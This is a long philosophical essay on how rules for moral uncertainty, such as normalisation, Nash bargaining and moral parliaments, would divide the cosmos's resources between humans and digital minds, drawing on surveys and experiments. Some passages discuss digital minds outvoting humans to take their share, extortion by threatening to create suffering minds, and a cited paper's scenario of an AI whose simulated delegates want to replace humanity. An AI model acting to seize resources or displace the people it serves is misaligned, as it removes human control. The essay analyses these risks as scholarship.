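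Variance can be finite even without a best option, if extreme values are improbable enough. Suppose a person thinks the cosmos could have been larger than it is, and that each doubling in size is one-eighth as likely as the one before. Each doubling multiplies the squared stakes on the impartial view by four, so it adds half as much to the variance as the last, and the total is finite. If each doubling were instead half as likely as the one before, it would add twice as much as the last, and the variance would be infinite. Dividing by an infinite spread would reduce every actual difference on the impartial view to zero, so humans would get the whole cosmos. Forethought's objection to scales that always set the best feasible future at 1 applies here too.

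According to MacAskill and colleagues, one advantage of variance is that, with suitable weights, it can handle many unlimited views. Gustafsson objects that if the weights come from a person's current credences about which options she will face, this amounts to narrow normalisation again, with the same problems. If they come from her fundamental prior, what she should do now depends on credences she had in the past, which he finds implausible. He also agrees with Pivato that the weights have no justification beyond making the method work. Tarsney's alternative is to compare only theories that share enough content. This avoids the problem because it doesn't use the spread of scores, but it leaves dissimilar theories without a common scale.

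### Can anyone be unfair to a theory?

The deepest objection to equal say is that theories are not people. A voter can complain if her ballot counts for less than her neighbour's, but nobody wrongs total utilitarianism by giving it too little influence. If little is at stake on a view, a person should presumably represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss this objection, and their answer depends on what normalisation is for. They distinguish three possible purposes:

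- It could reveal how the stakes on different views really compare.
- It could replace the real comparison with a fairer or safer one for the purpose of making decisions.
- It could provide a common scale for views that have no real comparison.

They don't choose between these. They disagree about whether equal say matters for the first, but think it clearly matters for the other two.

MacAskill and colleagues argue at length against range normalisation. In their example with 100 humans and 800 animals, it makes the humans worth only a fifth as much on the view that counts all sentient creatures as on the view that counts only humans. A person who came to care about animals would have to conclude that humans mattered less than she had thought, and so would someone who began to take digital minds seriously.

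They also describe a man who gradually becomes a nihilist. He first stops valuing art, then other people, and finally his own happiness. It seems natural to say that less and less matters to him. But if normalising gives every view the same spread, whatever he still values becomes more important each time he gives something up, until he gives up the last thing and everything stops mattering at once.

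The second purpose is more relevant to digital minds. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the utility monster, and suggest that one might think it unfair for a being with such strong preferences to have enormous sway over everyone else. On this reading, a person could accept that far more is at stake on the impartial view and still limit its influence. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that normalisation does prevent fanaticism, but that it makes decisions unacceptably insensitive to the stakes. In the two-view model, range normalisation gives humans 0.33% whether digital minds are as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being or a million times more efficient. Someone who finds it abhorrent that direct comparison gives humans nothing may welcome this, but she is then ignoring information she believes she has about the stakes.

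The third purpose avoids these objections because it covers cases where there is no real comparison to ignore. It is the one MacAskill and colleagues accept. It suits a human-centred view based on rights better than it suits utilitarianism for existing humans.

Suppose a person has 50% credence in the impartial view, 25% in utilitarianism for existing humans and 25% in a rights-based view that satiates in the same way but can't be compared with the other two. MacAskill and colleagues describe a natural procedure, which is to combine the comparable views first and then normalise the result against the others. They find a flaw in it, because two comparable views that nearly cancel out still contribute their full combined credence at the second stage. The views don't cancel out in this example. If digital minds are 120 times as efficient as humans, the impartial view dominates the first stage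 and enters the second with 75% of the weight. With equal ranges, the human share is then √(k/3) − k, or 0.19%, all of it due to the rights-based view.

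## Does it matter when the bargain is struck and what else is on the table?

Most of the human shares so far assume that the division of the cosmos is decided separately from other questions, by people who know how big the cosmos is. Dropping either assumption can change the share as much as switching to a different rule. The effect is strongest in bargaining, because what a party will give up on one question depends on what she can get on another.

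### One choice or several

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on helping homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense view. On the utilitarian view, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. On the common-sense view, killing one is much worse than letting two die, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. The table gives the utilitarian score first.

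| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny applies the Nash bargaining solution to each choice separately, she should toss a fair coin both times. All four outcomes are then equally likely, and the average score is 0 on both views. If she applies it to both choices together, she should reduce extinction risk and let two die. This scores 9 on both views because it follows each view on the choice that matters more according to that view.

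Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem for the bargaining approach. In principle Jenny should bargain over everything she will ever decide, but nobody can do that, and any smaller grouping of choices seems arbitrary. A usable rule should therefore lead to much the same choices under many different groupings.

They think maximising expected choiceworthiness passes this test, provided every view treats the choices as separable. But the exchange rate between the views must also stay fixed. Suppose Jenny has 51% credence in utilitarianism and, for each choice, rescales the two views so that their ranges are equal. She follows utilitarianism both times and kills someone if she takes the choices separately, but picks the compromise if she takes them together.

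The moral parliament has the same difficulty, as Newberry and Ord acknowledge. If delegates vote on a series of narrow questions, they can't give up something they barely care about for something that matters more to them later. But a single vote on a person's whole life would be unmanageable. Plant also lists the size of the bargain among the open questions for internal bargaining.

Whether questions are bargained over together or separately can determine whether humans get any of the cosmos. Suppose the human-centred view is linear in resources, credences are equal and the fallback scores zero on both views. Bargaining over the cosmos alone gives humans half. Now add a second question, such as who sets policy on Earth for the next century. Suppose control of Earth is worth 9 on the human-centred view and 1 on the impartial view, while the whole cosmos is worth 1 and 9 respectively. If each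 is divided evenly, each side scores 5. If the two sides bargain over both at once, the human-centred side takes Earth, the impartial side takes the whole cosmos, and each scores 9.

The human share of the cosmos has fallen from half to nothing, but the human-centred representative is better off by her own standards. If the value she places on cosmic resources satiates as in the illustrative two-view model (with k = 1/90,000), the same bundle lowers the human share from 0.33% to 0.10%. A small human share may therefore be part of a good deal for humans.

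### Before anyone knows the size of the universe

In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai restates an argument from an earlier post about trades between possible universes. Before learning how many resources the universe contains, a total utilitarian would give up influence in a small universe for more influence in a vast one, where she could do far more good. Someone with more modest wants would take the other side of the trade. Our universe seems small compared with what might have been possible, so perhaps a total utilitarian, or the utilitarian part of a morally uncertain person, should act as if she had made the trade and accept less influence here.

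The two-view model can show how large this effect might be. Suppose the universe's size is either 1 or 1,000, with equal probability. The two views have equal credence, and the fallback scores zero on both. Humans need a fixed amount of resources rather than a fixed fraction, so the human-centred score is a/(a + K), where a is the amount they receive and K is 1/90,000. The impartial score is the amount left for digital minds.

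If the representatives wait until they know the size, S, they maximise

a/(a + K) × (S − a), so a is approximately √(KS).

Humans get 0.0033 in the small universe and 0.105 in the large one, about 32 times as much, although they have hardly any use for the extra.

If the representatives bargain beforehand, they can move resources to where humans need them more. Each unit given to humans costs the impartial side the same in either universe, so the efficient deal gives humans the same amount in both. The average size is 500.5, and the representatives now maximise

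a/(a + K) × (500.5 − a), so a is approximately √(500.5K), or 0.075.

That is 7.5% of the small universe and 0.0075% of the large one.

| When the representatives bargain | Human share if small | Human share if large | Average amount for humans | Average human-centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning the size | 0.33% | 0.0105% | 0.054 | 0.9983 |
| Beforehand, with a fallback of zero | 7.5% | 0.0075% | 0.075 | 0.9999 |
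| Beforehand, with waiting as the fallback | 1.9% | 0.0019% | 0.019 | 0.9994 |

With a fallback of zero, early bargaining shifts the shares in the direction Dai's argument predicts, and the effect grows with the average size of the universe. Once the average exceeds about 90,000, humans get all of the small universe. A one-in-a-million chance of a universe a trillion times larger would be enough to push the average past that threshold. This resembles fanaticism, except that here the enormous stakes disadvantage the view that implies them.

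However, the impartial representative would not accept this deal if she could wait. Early bargaining raises the average amount humans receive from 0.054 to 0.075, and all of the increase comes from her side. Her real alternative to an early deal is the deal she would get later. If both sides use that later deal as their fallback, humans get 1.9% of the small universe and 0.0019% of the large one, and both sides do better than they would by waiting. The human share of the small universe is still almost six times what it would be if the two sides bargained after learning its size.

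### Can a deal that nobody made be binding?

A person who learns that her universe is small might object that her impartial side was never promised anything in a large one, so it would get nothing in return for giving humans 7.5%. The best reply is that both sides would have wanted such a deal before they knew the universe's size, and that people who abandon a deal as soon as it goes against them can never benefit from one. Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument, and then looks for sources of value beyond our universe.

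It is also unclear when the imaginary bargain took place. The figure of 7.5% assumes that the two sizes are equally likely and that the fallback is zero. If the person instead used her beliefs from a time when she gave the large universe a one-in-1,000 chance, humans would get only 0.47% of the small universe. She would have to decide which of her past beliefs should count, much as she would when choosing a prior for variance normalisation.

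In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lloyd agrees that this is a real problem for internal bargaining and moral parliaments, since a person could end up governed by the "dead hand" of her old evidence. He suggests she should honour only the deals her representatives would have made if they had known then what she knows now. In this example, they would have known the universe was small, so humans would get 0.33%.

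Lloyd's suggestion works well when the old evidence was misleading. But applied strictly, it also seems to cancel ordinary insurance, where both parties judged the odds correctly and one was unlucky. His own property rights approach allows representatives to insure each other, so he needs a way to tell a bad bet from a good one that lost. Still, if a person has made no commitment about universes of different sizes, 0.33% seems easier to defend than 7.5%.

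### Deals between real groups

Real groups can make such promises in advance. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that groups competing for power may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) raises the concern that some of these deals are possible only before an intelligence explosion, a period when AI causes extremely rapid progress.

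One of Forethought's examples has the same structure as the trade between universes. Annie and Bob will each receive 100 units of resources if the total is large and 10 if it is small, with equal probability. Annie cares only about the average amount she receives, while Bob dislikes risk. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the total is large, and she agrees to pay him 8 if it is small. The deal raises Annie's average from 55 to 66. To Bob, the original gamble was worth as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and the deal raises that to 35.5. Once they learn the total, whoever has to pay will no longer want the deal.

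As another example, suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of dominating the other completely. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each country values every tenfold increase equally. Each would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both should much prefer 5,000 each. At even odds, 2% of the resources is enough to offer both countries a deal as good as the gamble. If one country's chance of winning rose to 99%, matching the gamble for both would take 91%. Neither country can predict which way the odds will move, so both should expect the gains from a deal to shrink while they wait.

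Early deals are also risky because people may give away things whose value they don't yet understand. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth. Most people quickly sold them for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can stake, perhaps to 10%, and cancelling deals that later prove to have been clearly unwise at the time.

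Forethought also suggests in *Convergence and Compromise* that timing matters. If Nash bargaining took place now, many people might be satisfied with goods they soon have enough of. Once they were very rich, they would care mainly about goods they never tire of, and would be harder to satisfy. In the two-view model, if humans already own 1% of the cosmos securely and the rest will go unused without a deal, then at equal credence they get 10% instead of 0.33%. If they value everything beyond their first 1% linearly, they get 50.5%. Someone who wants resources to go to digital minds therefore has a reason to strike the bargain before humans become rich.

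The essay is optimistic about moral trade, in which people with different values make exchanges that each side thinks improve the world. If most people care little about digital minds but could improve their welfare using few resources, a minority who care a great deal could pay them to do it. The gains can be smaller when people's values look alike. For example, two groups that worship different deities may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Because some views can be satisfied with so few resources, Forethought recommends setting aside at least a small fraction of all resources for them.

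### Threats

Threats could undo much of this benefit. In one of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

Threats of this kind would be easier to make with digital minds, because software that can run billions of happy minds could presumably run billions of suffering ones. In the two-view model with equal credence, suppose the human-centred side threatens to create suffering minds, an outcome that scores −9 on the impartial view. If the parties treat that outcome as the fallback, the human share rises from 0.33% to 1.05%. If the impartial side instead threatens humans with a fate that scores −9 on the human-centred view, the human share falls to 0.10%.

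These changes in the human share may be a small part of the harm. If suffering counts for 100 times as much as the happiness that the same resources could produce, using 1% of all resources to carry out threats cancels out the good done with the other 99%. Forethought thinks that without such threats, trade and compromise could produce a nearly ideal future on every kind of view it considers except those on which value is linear in resources. If people use even a small but meaningful fraction of resources to carry out threats, a nearly ideal future seems likely only on a view that caps total value, adds good and bad together and does not weigh bad things much more heavily than good ones.

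Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires large sacrifices. It is unsure whether the parties would agree on a legal system that prevented them, or whether such a system would last. It also says it has not studied threats in depth. Researchers publish little on the subject, partly because discussing threats could make them more likely.

A morally uncertain person can stipulate that her imaginary representatives never threaten each other. Real groups can't rule out threats this way, and those who care most about preventing suffering may be the least willing to threaten to cause it in return. They could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

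### Keeping the split once digital minds outnumber humans

A fair split might also not last. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds greatly outnumbered humans, ordinary democratic principles would give them control over taxes, welfare payments and the property system. The digital minds could then vote to take the human share.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds who live very good lives and want to preserve the arrangement. These minds would also have to make sure later generations supported it. If 1% of digital minds opposed the arrangement and their numbers doubled each year relative to everyone else's, they would be a majority within seven years.

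To judge whether such measures are fair, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we would accept them for humans in a similar situation. They imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably limit births, perhaps by rationing permits or making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that nobody could win an election by making the most copies, perhaps by requiring a person to share her vote with her duplicates. If these rules would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds that can copy themselves.

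This test supports limits on copying better than it supports a reserved human share, because the limits would apply to anyone who could copy themselves, whereas the reserved share would permanently favour one group. Shulman and Bostrom think it would help if the digital minds endorsed the arrangement. But if the minds were designed to endorse it, their agreement is weak evidence that it is fair.

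Shulman and Bostrom recognise this problem and compare it to genetically engineering children to hold particular values, which many people would find objectionable. They see two differences. Parents can leave a child's genes alone, but a digital mind's designers may have no default and have to choose some preferences. And an engineered child might have deeper desires that conflict with the ones her parents chose, while designers could perhaps avoid such conflicts in a digital mind. Having to choose some preferences does not entitle designers to choose whatever suits humans.

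If digital minds stopped supporting the arrangement, humans would have to renegotiate, probably from a weaker position. The bargain would then be between groups with power rather than between moral views with credences. Suppose the two groups have equal weight in Nash's formula, and that without an agreement one side would take everything. The fallback then depends on how likely humans are to win. The table again uses k = 1/90,000.

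| Chance that humans would win everything without a deal | Human share under Nash bargaining |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0.032% |
| 0.1% | 0.0095% |
| 0% | 0 |

Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01% is close to what humans could negotiate if they had a one-in-1,000 chance of winning, but if they had no chance, they would have nothing to bargain with.

Forethought suggests that planning to renegotiate may make an agreement easier to reach but also less stable. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be, and this provision may have made the treaty possible. But if one party has become stronger by the time of the review, the new terms will favour it. Knowing this, both parties may race to gain power beforehand, and the original agreement may collapse.

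Forethought proposes ways to make agreements between great powers last. One is for the powers to grow at matching rates, so that each could still punish the other for cheating. Humans probably couldn't keep pace with digital minds that copy themselves in seconds. Another proposal is for the parties to build an independent AI enforcer bound to uphold the agreement. This seems more promising, but humans would need to help design it while they still had the power to insist on its terms. Most of the digital minds it would govern would not exist yet, so others would have to negotiate for them and guess their needs.

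## Whose moral credences would set the split, and have the rules been tested?

The weights in these calculations could come from one decision-maker's credences, the spread of moral opinion in a population, or the power of the parties, which may differ widely. Suppose Maya is dividing the cosmos and has 30% credence in the human-centred view. In her society, 80% of people hold it. Humans would have a 1% chance of winning a conflict with digital minds. The table uses each figure in turn as the weight on the human-centred view in the two-view model, with k = 1/90,000 and a fallback of zero for Nash bargaining.

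| Source of the weight | Weight on the human-centred view | Human share, proportional division | Human share, Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's credence | 30% | 30% | 0.22% |
| Opinion in her society | 80% | 80% | 0.66% |
| Power | 1% | 1% | 0.03% |

The choice of weights changes the human share by a factor of 80 under proportional division and about 20 under Nash bargaining.

### Credence, opinion and power

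If Maya were giving away her own fortune, it would be natural for her to weight moral views by her own credences. She has less claim to do so when she decides for everyone. Other people's opinions could then matter as evidence about which view is correct, or because those people are entitled to a say. If they matter as evidence, she should give more weight to people who have thought hard about the question, but if people are entitled to a say, she should presumably count everyone equally.

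Designers of AI systems face the same choice. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* assumes that credences come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) leaves the choice of moral theories to the owners, regulators or affected people who must approve a system, and lets them rank the theories instead of giving each a percentage. A strict ranking would work badly in the two-view model. Humans would get the whole cosmos if the human-centred view came first, because that view always slightly prefers that humans have more, and they would get nothing if it came second.

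Counting opinions also requires deciding whose opinions count. Surveys do not yet include digital minds, and once such minds exist, their makers could decide what they believe. If someone added 72 billion minds that all held the impartial view to a world of 8 billion people who all held the human-centred view, support for the human-centred view would drop from 100% to 10%. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

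Methods that weight every agent's preferences equally, such as variance normalisation, have a further problem when the parties are minds rather than moral views. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a minimal system, such as a digital thermostat, might get the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. These methods also leave out the emotions people use to judge how strongly someone wants something. Maya could exclude thermostats, but she would have to make a moral judgement about which minds count before applying the rule.

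Weights based on power avoid this problem, since a thermostat has no power. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that such weights come close to "might makes right". On some contractarian theories, which derive moral rules from what the parties would agree to, a great advantage in power would entitle humans to a similarly great share. Bostrom and Shulman note that these theories may also give extra weight to AIs that could one day greatly help or harm humans. Weights based on power could therefore favour humans today and digital minds later, even if neither side's moral claims had changed.

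### What people think about digital minds

The available surveys are mostly about whether AI systems could have experiences and what rights they should then have. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 US adults. Its definition of subjective experience covered both perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain.

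| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability that an AI system had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Median probability that one will by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median probability that one will by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Median probability that none ever will | 10% | 25% |
| Median confidence needed to give a system at least some moral consideration | 65% | 67% |
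| Agree that systems with subjective experience should have computing rights | 35% | 49% |
| Agree that developers should never choose to build such systems | 17% | 41% |

The survey's item on computing rights comes closest to a question about resources, because those rights included updates and maintenance, self-development and access to energy. Computing rights received the least support, along with autonomy and civil and political rights such as voting. Both groups were much more willing to give such systems responsibilities, such as treating others well. They were divided on whether to protect the systems' welfare for its own sake, and support for protecting the systems was closer to support for protecting businesses than to support for protecting animals.

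Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 3,500 US adults in 2021 and 2023 for *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024). One in five believed some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. A majority favoured restricting its development, whereas Dreksler and colleagues found no majority for a ban.

Experts expect opinion to remain split after digital minds arrive. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked 67 participants for forecasts, and about 50 answered each question on public opinion. Their median forecast was that 60% of citizens would believe that digital minds exist ten years after the first one was created. They expected 50% to support basic protection from harm and 30% to support civil rights beyond that.

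Experts also disagree about the moral status of AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 specialists in a Delphi study, which collects expert judgements over several rounds. One participant thought it exceedingly unlikely, though not impossible, that current methods would create anything deserving moral consideration. Another warned that treating advanced AI as a mere tool could normalise "a profound moral catastrophe".

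### From a survey answer to a credence

None of these percentages measures credence in the impartial view. A respondent can think that digital minds matter as much as humans and that it is still permissible for humans to favour their own kind. She can also support a right to energy without saying how much, or reject voting rights because she fears that copied minds would win every election.

The choice of survey question matters most under proportional division. Suppose Maya used the forecasts of public opinion and counted everyone who did not support a protection as holding the human-centred view. Humans would get 50% of the cosmos if she used the question about basic protection, and 70% if she used the one about civil rights. Under Nash bargaining with a fallback of zero, the same change would raise the human share only from 0.33% to 0.51%. So if the human-centred view satiates, rough weights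 are enough for Nash bargaining, and the fallback deserves more attention than the survey.

The answers about moral consideration also don't fit the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The typical respondent would need to be about two-thirds sure that a system has experiences before giving it any consideration. A total utilitarian would instead multiply the value at stake by the probability that the system has experiences, so she would favour digital minds 120 times as efficient as humans even if the chance that they had experiences were only 1%.

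Combining individual answers can also introduce error. An average credence of 50% can mean that half of a population is certain of each view, or that everyone is evenly torn between them. An evenly torn population might all accept the same compromise, while a divided one might fight over it. Averages can also hide very skewed answers. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the AI researchers' median probability of subjective experience in 2024 was 1%, but their mean was 12%.

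Deriving moral credences from studies of people's judgements is risky, according to *Accounting for Context* (2026), because many ways of combining those judgements violate the weak Pareto principle. This principle says that an option everyone prefers should come out ahead. The paper traces the violations to a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when researchers pool the groups.

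This could happen here. In a hypothetical survey, researchers ask 1,000 people whether they approve of a 1% human share, and another 1,000 whether they approve of a 10% share. Some respondents have AI companions and others don't.

| Proposed human share | Approval among people with AI companions | Approval among people without | Pooled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 36% |
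| 10% | 720 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 74% |

The 1% share is more popular in both groups, but the 10% share appears twice as popular overall because the researchers happened to ask mostly people with AI companions about it.

Opinions may also change quickly. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, notes that the public is still very sceptical about AI sentience but may become less so as people form emotional bonds with AI companions. Public beliefs could then diverge from expert ones, since a system's behaviour may be a poor guide to what happens inside it. A split based on opinion would depend on when the survey was taken, and companies that sell AI companions could influence the result.

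Finding one's own credences by introspection is hard too. *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (Davis, 2025) repeats an objection that any moral theory has amplified versions, which give the same advice but put far more at stake. Suppose a person has 50% credence in the impartial view and digital minds are 120 times as efficient as humans. Under the natural comparison of stakes, humans get nothing. If she moves 0.1% of her credence to a human-centred view with stakes 100,000 times as high, humans get about 65,000 galaxies. She could cancel the effect by amplifying the impartial view in the same way. Few people have credences precise enough to settle which amplified versions should get that 0.1%.

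### The Moral Parliament Tool

Researchers have tried several of the rules on charity budgets, simulated trolley problems and health policy. None of these tests involves dividing the future's resources between humans and digital minds, but they show how the rules behave when there are more than two views.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built the Moral Parliament Tool, a website on which users fill a parliament with worldviews and choose a rule for dividing a budget. Each worldview assigns weights from 0 to 1 to the features that might make an outcome valuable. These features cover:

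- who benefits, from humans to invertebrates
- whether the beneficiaries exist now or will exist later
- whether a project creates good things or prevents bad ones
- whether it promotes pleasure, flourishing or justice
- how much risk it involves

The tool's Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, values only justice and equity, and is strongly risk-averse. The original version has 19 invented charitable projects. The tool scores each project under each worldview by combining the size of the project's effects with how much the worldview values them.

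Rethink Priorities based one parliament on the 2019 survey of the effective altruism community. In that survey, 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. Two-thirds of the parliament's delegates were therefore utilitarians of various kinds. The delegates divided a budget among nine projects, three each for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

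Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues describe a version for health policy in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*. They used it to divide a budget among five responses to COVID-19, with equal representation for six worldviews, including a utilitarian one, a libertarian one and one that prioritises people in immediate danger.

| Rule | Effective altruism parliament | Health parliament |
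|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Catastrophic risks | No result, because the worldviews tie |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk | Everything to vaccine research |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare | Not given separately |
| Borda voting, which awards points by rank | Not given | Vaccine outreach |
| Approval voting | A broad mix | Vaccine outreach and research |
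| Proportional division and Nash bargaining | The broadest mix | A broad mix, but nothing for enforcing mask mandates |
| Maximin, which favours the least satisfied worldview | Not given | A nearly even split |

Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, found even larger differences. In one test, he gave equal credence to all the worldviews in the tool and kept the projects the same. In this and similar tests, at least 75% of the money, and sometimes nearly all of it, could go to global health, to animals or to catastrophic risks, depending only on the rule. When he added a tenth project, on cruel pest control, to a parliament of consequentialists, the Borda result changed substantially and the results of the other rules changed only slightly.

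The tool's Nash bargaining produces nearly the same results as proportional division because it uses proportional division as its fallback. In the two-view model, this fallback gives humans half of the cosmos when the views have equal credence. Maximin, by contrast, gives humans 0.33%, the share at which the two views score the same. It does so at every credence because it protects the least satisfied worldview equally, whether that worldview has one delegate or 99. Under approval voting, many shares could tie. If each side approved any split that scored at least 0.9 on its view, every human share from 0.01% to 10% would win unanimous approval.

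The tool can also test how sensitive each rule is to stakes. When Rethink Priorities made a project to warn the public about existential threats ten times larger in scale, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining began to favour it, but approval voting did not. This is consistent with the earlier result that multiplying all of a view's scores doesn't affect Nash bargaining, because here only one project's scale changed.

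Another version of the tool divides resources among animals whose sentience is uncertain, which is closer to the problem of digital minds. Rethink Priorities reports that shrimp win under both Borda and ranked-choice voting, but stresses that the result depends on contentious estimates of how likely the animals are to be sentient and how much welfare they can have. The same doubts would arise with digital minds, whose designers could also change their sentience and capacity for welfare.

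These exercises show how much the rules disagree but not which of them is right. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking participants which rule they find fairest, and whether they accept a rule's recommendations without knowing which rule produced them. They also doubt that the tool represents absolute prohibitions well, since it adds up a project's good and bad features. This could distort a human-centred view based on rights.

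Davis thinks a single randomised trial would be stronger evidence than the philosophical case for any one rule. He asks whether someone whose theory requires all the resources is more like a coalition partner who bargains hard or a terrorist whom parliaments exclude. A total utilitarian who wants every galaxy could seem like either, but she belongs in the negotiation if she would settle for 99% of them.

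### Trained agents and language models

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tested two voting rules by training simple AI agents on small grids. The agents faced versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer people or pushes a large man onto the track to stop it. The agents had credence in a utilitarian theory, which counted all harms, and a deontological one, which counted only harms the agent caused.

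Under Nash voting, each theory had the same number of votes to use over a series of decisions, and the agent multiplied each theory's votes by its credence in that theory. The method looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither theory can do better by changing only its own votes, and is different from Nash bargaining. In a single trolley problem, both theories used all their votes, so the one with more credence won whether the trolley threatened a few people or many. The agents became somewhat sensitive to the stakes when they faced two problems in a row and didn't know how many people the second would endanger, because it then made sense to save some votes.

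Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In another task, the agent could push the man, divert the trolley into two people or do nothing. Pushing was best on the utilitarian theory and worst on the deontological one, and diverting came second on both. The agents never deliberately chose to divert the trolley, even when the credences were nearly equal. They sometimes did after training in which each theory's votes were set without information about which opponent it faced. Withholding this information seems to encourage compromise, much as the delegates' belief in a lottery does in Newberry and Ord's parliament.

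Variance voting, which applies variance normalisation to the theories' preferences, responded to the stakes and found the compromise, but it failed a third test. This test added a "doomsday" option that scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. No agent chose it, but its presence made many agents switch from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

A calculation for a single choice shows why. Suppose diverting the trolley harms one person and doing nothing harms ten. With only these two options, normalising the variance lets the theory with more than 50% credence decide. With the doomsday option included, the standard deviation is 139 for the utilitarian theory and 4.5 for the deontological one. The utilitarian gain of 9 from diverting then counts as 9/139 = 0.065, and the deontological loss of 1 counts as 1/4.5 = 0.22, so the agent diverts the trolley only if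 its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 77%. Nash voting does not have this problem. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest choosing a rule for each situation according to which failures would do the most damage, rather than using one rule everywhere.

Language models can simulate delegates who argue. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler have built an Automated Moral Parliament from such models, partly as a safeguard against AI systems with badly specified goals. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) ran two debates on the same medical dilemma, each with six simulated participants. For the second, he replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist with a Kantian and a legal adviser. The other four participants took different positions this time, because the newcomers drew attention to moral injury, legal risk and public trust. In a parliament that deliberates, a view's influence would therefore depend partly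 on its credence and partly on how far its delegate can change the other delegates' minds.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that after six rounds of discussion, groups of identical models were more willing than a single model to accept violations of moral norms for the greater good. If the same happened with questions about digital minds, a simulated parliament could move towards the impartial view however its designers allocated the seats.

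*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) goes further by training models to negotiate when values conflict. But it also trains them to promote a particular goal, the continual expansion of agency, so they might not fairly consider a view that rejects this goal.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) imagines the case most relevant to dividing the cosmos's resources, in which a powerful AI simulates a moral parliament to decide what to do. The utilitarian delegates want to replace humanity, and the Kantians adamantly oppose this. The paper runs no experiment, and it warns that a moral parliament would not guarantee a good outcome for humans.

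### Which splits do people consider fair?

People could also judge the rules by their results. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked US adults to choose the best compromise among three health policies that affected three groups of equal size. In one example, one policy saved one group $1 per medical visit and the other two $101 each, while another saved every group $51. The first has the larger total (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201), which is what Nash's formula maximises.

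When the two methods disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the policy with the larger product in 116 of 216 responses and the one with the larger total in 37. Participants chose the larger product even more often when they had charts. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, also preferred the larger product, but in many of the cases where both methods picked the same policy, it chose that policy little more often than chance would predict.

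This finding supports Nash's formula, but using it would often make no difference to the human share. If the human-centred view satiates, Nash's formula and range normalisation agree at equal credence. The choice between them matters more if that view is linear, because every split then has the same total, but an even split has the highest product. The participants were comparing benefits to groups of people, all measured in the same units, so the study doesn't show that they would treat moral theories the same way.

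Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked participants for the morally best way for two other parties to divide a fixed amount. In one study, the parties were in a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation, and in another, they could trade with someone else instead. In both, participants overwhelmingly favoured the party with the stronger bargaining position, and standard bargaining models predicted their answers precisely. When the money was a donation and nobody was bargaining, participants favoured the disadvantaged party.

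People who saw the division of the cosmos as a negotiation might therefore approve of a small human share once digital minds were the stronger side. Their approval would not resolve Shulman and Bostrom's worry about power, since the intuition may itself be a habit of deferring to the strong. Nobody owns the galaxies yet, so the donation may be the better comparison. In that case, the same people might favour whichever side was worse off.
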